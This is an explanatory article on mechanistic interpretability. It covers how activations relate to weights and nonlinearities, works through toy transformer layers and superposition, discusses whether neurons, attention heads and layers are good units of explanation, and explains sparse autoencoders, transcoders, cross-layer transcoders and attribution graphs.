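# How interpretability based on activations relates to a model's weights and nonlinearities

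## What are a model's parameters, nonlinearities and activations?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that examines the inside of neural networks to try to explain how they turn inputs into outputs. A language model, for instance, takes in text and returns a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training adjusted millions or billions of numbers in the model until its predictions were good. Nobody wrote the resulting procedure, so researchers have to work out what those numbers do.

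Most explanations in interpretability research describe a network's activations, the numbers that arise inside it while it processes a particular text, rather than its parameters, the numbers set by training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) argues that such work has uncovered a good deal about what networks represent but little about how the parameters compute with those representations. How far an explanation of the activations also explains the parameters is unsettled.

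A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers learned in training, and they stay fixed while the model runs. Activations are the numbers the model computes from each input, so they change with the input. Nonlinearities are fixed mathematical functions applied between the weight matrices, and they contain no trained numbers. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the parameters to a compiled computer program and the activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs.

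### One token through one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a small one is enough to show how they work. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters to break it into parts. As an example, we can follow the last token of the input "The capital of France is" through this model.

The model first looks up the token's vector of 768 numbers in a table. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The stream is a running total that every layer adds to, and it does no processing itself. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as "reading" from the stream and "writing" to it. Reading means multiplying the stream vector by a matrix, and writing means adding a result back to the stream.

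Each layer has two parts, and the first is attention, which moves information between positions. It multiplies the stream vector x at every position by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at "is" with the key at "France" gives a score, and so on for each position up to and including "is" itself. Attention divides the scores by a constant and passes them through softmax, a nonlinearity that turns any list of scores into positive weights adding up to 1. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Writing a_ij for the weight that position i gives to position j, the result at position i is

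W_O Σ_j a_ij W_V x_j

which is a weighted average of the values, multiplied by an output matrix W_O. The layer adds this to the stream. If "France" got a large weight, the position of "is" now holds some information about France.

The small model runs six such operations in parallel in each layer. Each is an attention head with its own share of the four matrices. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head does two separable jobs. W_Q and W_K determine which positions it draws on, and W_V and W_O determine what it copies from them. If the attention weights are held fixed, the rest of the head is linear, and W_O W_V acts as one matrix.

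After attention comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position by itself. It has an up matrix W_in, a nonlinearity s and a down matrix W_out:

h = s(W_in x)

y = W_out h

In the small model, W_in maps the stream's 768 numbers to 3,072, one for each neuron. The function s acts on each of these separately, and W_out maps the results back to 768 numbers, which the layer adds to the stream. The simplest choice for s is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The small model uses GELU, a smooth function with a similar shape.

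Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that attention mainly moves information between positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. They also note that newer models vary the design. Llama 3, for example, has a gated MLP, which multiplies two projections of x together before applying the down matrix. The formulas above omit constant terms and a rescaling of the stream before each part. Elhage and colleagues show that both can mostly be folded into the neighbouring matrices.

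After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream vector into a score for each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each layer has four attention matrices of 768 by 768 and two MLP matrices of 768 by 3,072. That is about 7 million weights per layer, or 28 million across the four layers. The model's other 39 million weights are in the table of token vectors, which is also the final matrix.

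### A layer small enough to work by hand

Shrink the MLP to two inputs, two neurons and two outputs, with ReLU between the matrices. Let W_in have the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and let W_out have the rows (1, 2) and (3, −1). For the input (2, 3), the up matrix gives 2 − 3 = −1 and 2 + 3 = 5. ReLU changes the −1 to 0. The down matrix then gives 0 + 2·5 = 10 and 0 − 5 = −5. Swapping the two inputs changes more than one would guess:

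| Input x | W_in x | h, after ReLU | Output y | Layer acts as the matrix with rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | (−1, 5) | (0, 5) | (10, −5) | (2, 2) and (−1, −1) |
| (3, 2) | (1, 5) | (1, 5) | (11, −2) | (3, 1) and (2, −4) |

The matrix in the bottom row is W_out times W_in. Without the ReLU, the layer would be equivalent to that one matrix for every input, so it wouldn't need two. With the ReLU, the first neuron is off at (2, 3), so the layer acts as a different matrix there, even though its weights are the same. A layer's effect on an input therefore depends on both its weights and which neurons the input turns on.

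The last column of the table shows the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. At (2, 3), raising the first input by 0.1 moves the output from (10, −5) to (10.2, −5.1), which matches the entries 2 and −1. A Jacobian describes the function only locally. The one for (2, 3) gives wrong predictions at (3, 2), and with a smooth nonlinearity like GELU, the Jacobian changes a little whenever the input changes.

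The Jacobian at (2, 3) also has a special form, because both its rows are multiples of (1, 1). Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one and write it u v^T, here with u = (2, −1) and v = (1, 1). Each entry is a number from u times a number from v. Multiplying it by an input gives

u v^T x = (v · x) u

so the matrix boils the input down to one number, its dot product with v, and returns that many copies of u. For (2, 3) the number is 5 and the output is 5 times (2, −1), or (10, −5). The input (1, −1) is at right angles to v, so its dot product is zero and nothing comes out. In the words of Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, v determines what the piece reads and u determines what it writes. In this layer v is the second row of W_in and u is the second column of W_out, so the piece is everything that the second neuron contributes when it is on.

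The same applies between layers. If an earlier piece writes along (2, −1), a later piece that reads along (1, 0) picks up 2 units of it, and one that reads along (1, 2) picks up none, since 1·2 − 2·1 = 0. Elhage and colleagues multiply whole matrices in this way to get "virtual weights", which measure how much of an earlier layer's output a later layer reads.

Any weight matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces. To see this for W_in, take its first row and leave the rest blank, then do the same with its second row:

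W_in = (1, 0)(1, −1)^T + (0, 1)(1, 1)^T

Going column by column works just as well:

W_in = (1, 1)(1, 0)^T + (−1, 1)(0, 1)^T

Both sums are exact, but their pieces read and write along different directions, and the matrix can be split in infinitely many other ways. Cao and colleagues stress that the weights alone do not determine which split matches the operations the model carries out. Exact sums are easy to find, so the main difficulty in explaining a model from its weights is finding a meaningful one.

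### Removing a part and measuring the effect

Ablation tests whether part of a model matters by removing or shrinking it and seeing what changes. At the input (3, 2), setting the first neuron of the toy layer to zero moves the output from (11, −2) to (10, −5), and halving it gives (10.5, −3.5). At (2, 3), either change has no effect because the neuron is already at zero. Ablation can target an activation or a piece of a weight matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues build on the observation that networks seem not to use all their parameters on every input. For example, a ReLU neuron may be off, or a piece of a weight matrix may respond to a direction at right angles to the current activations.

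Cross-entropy loss measures how well a language model predicts real text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. The small model of Bushnaq and colleagues has a loss of 2.71 on text held back from training, the same as a model that always gave the right token a probability of one in fifteen.

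KL divergence compares two sets of predictions, such as a model's predictions before and after an ablation, without checking either against the actual text. It is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all tokens, where p is a token's original probability and q is its new one. If the original model gave two tokens 0.5 each and the altered model gives them 0.75 and 0.25, the divergence is 0.14. It would be 0 if nothing had changed. KL divergence can reveal damage that doesn't show up in the loss. For example, if an ablation leaves the right token's probability at 0.25 but changes the probabilities of the wrong ones, the loss stays at 1.39 while the KL divergence rises.

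### Why a pattern in activations has two possible sources

Suppose someone studies the toy layer only through its activations, on data where both inputs are positive and the second is always one more than the first, such as (2, 3), (5, 6) and (1, 2). The first neuron always receives −1, so it never turns on, and all the outputs fall on a single line along (2, −1). That person would naturally conclude that the layer has one working neuron and writes in one direction, which is accurate for this data. The line's direction comes from the weights, since (2, −1) is a column of W_out, but the outputs all stay on that line because of the data. An input of (3, 2) would turn on the first neuron and move the output off the line.

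In a toy layer, one can settle this by looking at the matrices, but nobody has a list of the regularities in a real model's training text. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) expect the problem to be common. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, they argue that activations are transformed inputs and that real data contain far more statistical structure than a finite model can learn to use, so some of that structure will appear in the activations even though no later step depends on it. Even a pattern that is easy to name is weak evidence about training, because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic scores of how well explanations fit activation patterns do not distinguish trained models from random ones.

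Researchers nonetheless had sensible reasons to begin with activations. One is that there are fewer numbers to study. The residual stream of the small model has 768 dimensions at each position, while a single up matrix holds 2.4 million weights. Chughtai and Bushnaq consider this a good reason, despite their doubts. Another reason is that researchers can link activations to the text that produced them. A researcher can run the model over a large collection of documents, pull out the passages where some activation is highest, and read them. If they all concern cooking, the researcher has a hypothesis to test about what the activation represents. A weight has the same value on every passage, so it can't be used to rank passages in this way. Sparse autoencoders rebuild activations from a small number of learned elements, and researchers depend on this kind of reading to label those elements.

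Olah goes further and argues that the weights cannot be understood before the activations. A parameter only describes how some activations affect others, so understanding it requires knowing what those activations represent, just as the line of code y = x + 5 means nothing until one knows what x and y stand for. Olah still treats understanding the parameters as the goal, because they are a finite description of what the network does on every possible input, and there are far too many inputs to examine one by one.

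## Why are neurons, attention heads and layers often poor units of explanation?

A single neuron, attention head or layer often does several unrelated jobs, and one job is often spread across several of them. They are the obvious units to try because a transformer is already divided into them, and they would be convenient because each has its own weights. A neuron in an MLP, for example, has one row of W_in and one column of W_out, so anyone who knew what the neuron stood for would know what those weights were for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field, concludes that none of the three gives a natural way to divide up a network. Newer results make the case against neurons look weaker than it did at the time of that review.

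### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features of the input, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. Polysemantic neurons seem to be common in language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) compares neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, with latents, the learned elements of a sparse autoencoder. The researchers inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random latents by hand and found the neurons much harder to interpret, typically because they responded in several unrelated contexts. In a comparison of 100 of each, the latents were again more interpretable, and they scored higher on an automated rating of specificity.

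The usual explanation is superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions or neurons by letting them overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that it can arise in a very small network. The input x is a list of n features. Each is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so a high S makes the features sparse, or rarely present. A matrix W squeezes the n features into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and the same matrix transposed tries to recover them:

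h = W x

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

Training adjusts W and the constants b to make x' as close as possible to x, giving more weight to important features. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. Without the ReLU, the best network represents the m most important features in directions at right angles to each other and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same as long as most features are usually present. As features become sparser, meaning they are present less often, it begins to represent more than m of them, with some at angles other than 90 degrees.

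Three equally important features in two dimensions are enough to see why. The best overlapping arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions

w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (−0.5, 0.87), w_3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others. These overlaps cause interference: when one feature is present, the readings for the other two change as well. If every feature is either 0 or 1 and b is zero, the network does the following:

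| Features present | h | W^T h | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A single feature comes back perfectly because the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. Two features active together each come back at half strength, and three cancel out. Whether the overlap is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, the triangle's average squared error is about 0.00015. Dropping the third feature and always guessing zero for it gives an error of 0.01, more than sixty times as much. If each is present half the time, the triangle's error is 0.56 and the error from dropping a feature is 0.5, so dropping one is better.

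The first coordinate of h in this example responds to all three features, but it isn't a polysemantic neuron. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating all three directions together wouldn't change anything the network does, so the coordinates have no special status. The same is true of the residual stream. An MLP's neurons, by contrast, form what researchers call a privileged basis, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately and this encourages features to align with individual neurons. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the middle of their toy network, with ten features and five neurons, some neurons represented a single feature. More became polysemantic as the features got sparser, and both kinds could occur in one network. A similar network computed the absolute values of its inputs in superposition, so features can overlap during computation as well as in storage.

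Superposition also makes the weights harder to read. In the triangle, the matrix W^T W has an entry of −0.5 linking the first feature to the second. This weight is only a side effect of packing three directions into a plane, but someone who took it literally would conclude that the network uses the first feature to suppress the second. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such weights a central difficulty in going from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to explaining it in general.

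It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Sharkey and colleagues consider it an open question whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally right or just useful. Researchers have observed that many neurons respond to unrelated things, and this would remain true even if superposition were the wrong explanation.

### Heads with several jobs, and jobs with several heads

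Attention heads have the same problem. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examined all 144 heads in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles.

Researchers can miss this partly because they often study a head on a single task. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on a broad range of text. Earlier work had singled out one of these heads because it helps the model keep track of line width. At each newline, it attends to (gives a large weight to) the previous newline. On ordinary text, the head also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and does something similar with years. The model's tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. The head's queries, keys and outputs fall into separate clusters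 for the three behaviours, so they are probably distinct. A stricter test would be to split the head into three and check that together they reproduce the original. The head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the example texts nor the analysis of individual cases had revealed.

Other heads may be less polysemantic than they first appear. The same model has a head that picks out the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found that it is also active in dialogues and in texts that label the sentiment of examples, but in each case it seems to copy whatever earlier processing has marked as relevant. Their best guess is that the head does this one general thing, but they aren't fully convinced because they don't have a description precise enough to test. Whether a head counts as polysemantic thus depends partly on how general a description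 one accepts.

Several heads can also compute something together that none of them could compute alone. Suppose a model should predict "loan" if both "bank" and "interest" have appeared, but not if only one has. A single head can't do this because its output is a weighted average of what it copies from each word. If it copies nothing useful from either word alone, it gets nothing useful from the two together. Two heads can do it if the first attends to "bank" and adds 1 to the score for "loan", while the second attends to "interest" where possible and otherwise to "bank", subtracting 1 when it attends to "bank". Neither head copies anything from other words, so the score rises only when both words have appeared.

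| Words so far | First head adds | Second head adds | Total for "loan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "interest" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "bank" and "interest" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Anyone studying the heads separately would think that the first predicts "loan" after "bank" and that the second opposes it. Only the sum of the heads' outputs implements the rule that both words must be present. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* argues that training pushes models to spread computations over heads in this way when the output at one position must depend nonlinearly on several earlier tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of their small model into parts, they also found parts that spanned several heads.

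Heads in different layers can also work in sequence. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues saw a head attend from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of the "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. The later head tends to connect places that don't belong together, and it could connect these two only because the earlier head had copied that information. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

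### Features that persist or build up across layers

Layers are a much coarser unit, and their boundaries matter less because what a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A feature written by layer 3 will normally still be present at layer 10, so someone who analyses each layer separately will keep finding it and may count it as many features. Features can also build up gradually. If three layers each add a third of the strength that a later layer needs, no single layer has computed the feature.

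Sharkey and colleagues cite research suggesting that representations in language models can span several layers. They say that experiments that edited or intervened on single layers also indicate that a layer is too coarse a unit. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) offers some indirect support. Its autoencoder, which draws on several layers, found over 4,000 interpretable features, while two standard autoencoders trained on one layer found over 1,000 each. The paper concludes that learning from a single layer limits what an autoencoder can find. But this is fairly weak evidence about the model's own computation. The counts depend on how strongly a feature must be active to be included, and an autoencoder with access to more layers could find more features even if each belonged to one layer.

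### The case for neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the view that neurons are a poor starting point for explanation in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits, small sets of parts that account for a model's behaviour on some task. If neurons were poor units, a circuit made of them should need far more parts than one made of autoencoder latents.

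Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has over 450,000 MLP neurons. The model should score "are" above "is" after "The parents", and "is" above "are" after "The parent". The test used four kinds of sentence, some with a distracting noun between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to choose a circuit and 40 others to test it. They measured the model's margin, which is its score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one.

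To test a circuit, they ablated everything outside it by setting each of those activations to its average over a dataset. Faithfulness is the share of the margin that survives:

faithfulness = (margin with only the circuit − margin with everything ablated) / (full margin − margin with everything ablated)

The faithfulness is 0.9 if the margin is 4 for the full model, 3.6 for the circuit alone and 0 with everything ablated. They also computed the same fraction after ablating only the circuit, a measure they call completeness. It should fall to zero if the circuit contains everything that matters.

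Earlier comparisons of neurons with learned latents often treated the MLP's output y, after the down matrix, as the "neurons". Arora and colleagues instead used the activations h before the down matrix, which the nonlinearity acts on separately. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better way of choosing neurons, about 200 of them gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the latents of sparse autoencoders trained on the same model. The autoencoder circuits had some advantage in this comparison because they could include the part of an activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Neurons remained competitive in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

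A second experiment, on the chat version of the same Llama model, used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. For this question, the method found 257 highly influential neurons. The researchers sorted 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and then scaled the activations in each group. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions. An earlier Anthropic study had found the same six groups in a different model, using learned substitutes for the MLP layers.

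This is good evidence that neurons can be useful parts of an explanation, but a small circuit doesn't have to consist of monosemantic neurons. One neuron in the agreement circuit has strongly negative activations on plural subjects in English and positive ones on what look like plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. The second role never comes up in a test with only English sentences. The connections are also less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most influential neurons, it took about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their result also doesn't support using layers as units of explanation, because the neurons they grouped under "capital" come from six layers between 3 and 20.

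### How the method changes the verdict

Testing every possible set of neurons is infeasible, so Arora and colleagues used attribution, which estimates each neuron's influence from gradients. The simplest version compares a sentence with its counterpart, for example "The parents" with "The parent". It multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the margin changes with that activation. The gradient can be misleading when there are nonlinearities later in the network. If a neuron feeds into a ReLU that is off, the gradient along that path is zero, even if a larger change in the neuron's activation would switch the ReLU on.

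Integrated gradients, the standard remedy, averages the gradient over several steps between the two activations. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, but their alternative, RelP, needs only one. It holds the attention weights, the rescaling of the stream and part of the MLP's nonlinearity fixed, so that most of the model becomes linear for a given input. The multiplication in Llama's gated MLP is still nonlinear, and ordinary attribution would count its product twice. If the two factors are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but crediting each factor with its value times its gradient gives 3·2 + 2·3 = 12. RelP therefore halves the gradient there. These changes affect only which neurons are chosen, and the researchers tested the resulting circuits on the unaltered model.

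When ranked with integrated gradients, neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder latents. Ranking them with RelP closed the gap. The weights and neurons were the same in both cases, so part of the neurons' apparent disadvantage came from the ranking method.

The threshold matters as well. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) treated each neuron as an autoencoder latent and ran it through SAEBench, a standard set of tests for autoencoders. They tested five models, once with all the neurons and once with only the ten most active at each token. They also included transcoders, which are wide, sparse substitutes for an MLP layer. Some results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B are below. The explanation score measures how well a language model can predict where a unit is active from a short description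 of it, and the probing score measures how well a few units can identify properties of a text, such as its sentiment.

| Units | Explanation score | Probing score | Share of variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder latents | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| All neurons | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

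Keeping only the top ten neurons almost closes the gap with autoencoder latents in explanation scores, but it discards 84% of the variance in the layer's output and lowers the probing score. Neurons can therefore look nearly as good as latents or clearly worse, depending on the measure. Neurons with random weights also score close to trained ones, so these scores have the same weakness as the automatic scores discussed earlier. Autoencoders were clearly better on a test of separating features that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession. Neurons did better on another test because they were less likely to split a simple concept into many pieces.

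Ye and colleagues also had a team member judge 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from. The judge could make sense of 14 neurons, 18 neurons from the top-ten version, 15 autoencoder latents and 27 transcoder latents, although more than half of those 27 responded to something superficial like a particular word. The sample is small and had only one judge, but the result contrasts with the large advantage for latents in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. One possible reason is that the autoencoders in that work reconstructed the residual stream, which collects the output of all earlier layers, while Ye and colleagues' autoencoders reconstructed the output of a single MLP.

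A threshold can also be applied to the wrong quantity. Arora and colleagues note that an influential earlier comparison, which favoured learned substitutes, kept the neurons with the largest activations rather than those with the most influence on the answer. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that even selection by activation can work after a small correction. Keeping only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B changed the model's predictions a lot, but after they trained one linear map to adjust the output of the kept neurons, the KL divergence from the original predictions was lower than with transcoders. The transcoders still reconstructed the layer's output better.

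### When a neuron is a good unit

How interpretable a neuron looks depends heavily on how strongly the chosen texts activate it. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well a judge could tell apart the texts that activate different units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents on the texts where each neuron was most active, but noticeably worse on texts from across the whole range of activation. A neuron may therefore look monosemantic to someone who reads only its top examples.

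Neurons also seem to be better units of explanation in later layers. In Gemma 3 4B, transcoder latents that copy a single neuron are rare in the early layers and common from the middle onwards, and Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic. Ye and colleagues likewise found that neurons in later layers usually better separated different facts about the same thing, such as a country's capital and its continent.

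Whether neurons are suitable units also depends on what one wants to find. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder latent was most active on the intended phrase in about 76% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. Yet the neurons had scored 0.988 out of 1 at telling texts with the phrase from texts without it, so a unit can carry information about a phrase without being a detector for it. Individual neurons can also fail to isolate broader concepts. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active, and none of them is specific to red. Some transcoder latents combine two to four neurons and respond to red alone, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

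Weak activations are the harder problem for someone trying to explain the weights. A neuron has the same row of W_in and column of W_out whether it is strongly or weakly active, so a label based on its strongest activations explains only part of what those weights do.

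## How do methods fitted to activations describe a layer, and how do they connect to its weights?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders are separate networks that researchers train on a model's activations. A cross-layer transcoder is also a separate network trained this way, and it imitates all of the model's MLP layers together. Training these networks doesn't change the model's weights, so researchers have to work out separately how the latents relate to those weights.

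### Rebuilding activations and imitating a layer

An SAE takes in an activation vector x, such as the residual stream after layer 10, and computes

z = s(W_enc x + b_enc)

x' = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z has one number per latent, and the nonlinearity s, often ReLU, leaves most of them at zero. Each latent has a row of W_enc, its encoder direction, which determines how active it is. It also has a column of W_dec, its decoder direction, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. In the simplest version, training minimises

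‖x − x'‖² + λ Σ z_i

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises active latents, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to decades of research on sparse coding and note that by mid-2024 SAEs could extract features from models with billions of parameters.

Although an SAE has the same general shape as an MLP, it is trained to reconstruct its own input, so it can show what the stream contains after layer 10 but not how layer 10 produced it. Training one SAE before an MLP and another after it doesn't solve this problem. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an earlier latent affects a later one through the MLP's neurons, so the size of the effect changes with the input. The sign can also change. In the two-neuron layer worked through earlier, raising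 the first input lowers the second output at (2, 3) but raises it at (3, 2).

A transcoder uses the same two formulas with a different target. Its input is the MLP's input, and training compares its output TC(x) with the MLP's output:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ z_i

For the two-neuron layer, a transcoder could have a single latent that reads along (1, 1) and writes along (2, −1). At (2, 3) it would give the layer's exact output, (10, −5). At (3, 2) it would give (10, −5) again instead of (11, −2), a squared error of 1 + 9 = 10. A second latent that reads along (1, −1) and writes along (1, 3) would remove this error and add λ to the penalty, since its activation at (3, 2) is 1.

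These two latents are the layer's two neurons. Transcoders for real layers are much wider. Those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, have 163,840 latents each. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as accurate as SAEs for a given sparsity. In a blind comparison, the researchers could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents.

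The nonlinearity often differs from the model's as well. In a gated MLP, a neuron's activation is σ(g) u, where g and u are its two projections and σ(g) is close to zero for negative g and close to g itself for large positive g. A strongly active neuron therefore computes roughly

g u = ¼ [(u + g)² − (u − g)²]

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that such a neuron has two effective encoder directions. It responds to the sum of its two weight rows when u is positive and to their difference when u is negative. A ReLU latent has only one encoder direction, so copying the neuron takes at least two latents. Even then the match is approximate, because doubling both u and g roughly quadruples the neuron's activation but only doubles that of a ReLU latent without a constant term.

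### One latent, many layers

Features can build up over several layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer may then learn a similar latent again and again. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, addressed this with the cross-layer transcoder. A latent in layer k reads from the stream at that layer but has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output of layer k and of every later layer:

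a_k = JumpReLU(W_enc,k x_k)

y'_m = Σ_{k ≤ m} W_dec,k→m a_k

JumpReLU sets anything below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 2, it turns 1.5 into 0 and leaves 3 as it is. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

Σ_m ‖y_m − y'_m‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖w_i‖ a_i)

Here y_m is the real output of the MLP in layer m, c is a constant and w_i is all the decoder directions of latent i joined into one vector. The penalty includes the length of w_i so that training can't lower it just by making a latent's activation tiny and its decoder huge. Because tanh levels off, doubling its input from 1 to 2 raises the penalty only from 0.76 to 0.96, so the penalty depends mostly on whether a latent is active at all.

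Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude Haiku 3.5. The largest one for the research model averaged 88 active latents per token and had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, the figures were 235 latents and 21.7%. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained one on GPT-2 Small with 49,152 latents per layer, sixteen times the number of neurons.

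| | Input | Target | Nonlinearity | Layers it writes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | Stream at its layer | None of its own; the whole model learns to predict tokens | GELU or a gated product | Its own |
| SAE | Activations at one place | The same activations | ReLU or similar | None; it rebuilds its input |
| Transcoder | MLP's input | MLP's output | ReLU or similar | Its own |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Stream at every layer | Outputs of all MLPs | JumpReLU or ReLU | Its own and all later ones |

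Cross-layer transcoders give considerably shorter explanations because their latents can write to later layers. When the 18-layer model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next, using per-layer transcoders. With a cross-layer transcoder, latents in layer 1 replaced the chain. But no MLP in the model can write directly into the output of a later MLP, so the shorter explanation has a different causal structure from the model. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that the sparsity penalty can favor several one-step shortcuts over a real chain of steps.

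### Swapping the MLPs for latents

Once a cross-layer transcoder has learned to predict every MLP's output, researchers can substitute its predictions for the MLPs to make a replacement model. Attention still works as before, but each layer now receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers below. The transcoder wasn't trained on such inputs, and the errors can compound. The best replacement for the 18-layer model had the same top prediction as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the test was harder than one on ordinary text. Goodfire reports a token accuracy of 59% for GPT-2 Small.

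A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, the denominators it uses to rescale the stream, and the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction. They then hold these fixed. For example, if an MLP gives (10, −5) and the transcoder predicts (9.5, −5), they add a constant error term of (0.5, 0) to the prediction.

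The local model's outputs now match the original's exactly, but only because the researchers have added back whatever the transcoder missed, so the match would be exact however bad the transcoder was. It also holds only for this prompt, since the frozen attention weights and error terms would be wrong for any other. The procedure does make the model simpler, because freezing attention and rescaling leaves the latents' thresholds as the only nonlinearities, so everything between one latent and another is linear.

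### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model arrived at its output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents at each position, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. An edge from a source latent s to a target t has the weight

A_st = a_s w_st

where a_s is the activation of s. The number w_st is a sum over every linear route from the decoder of s to the encoder of t, either straight along the stream or through attention heads. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which built such graphs for Gemma 3 4B with per-layer transcoders, writes it as a product of the source's decoder, the frozen Jacobian of the model and the target's encoder.

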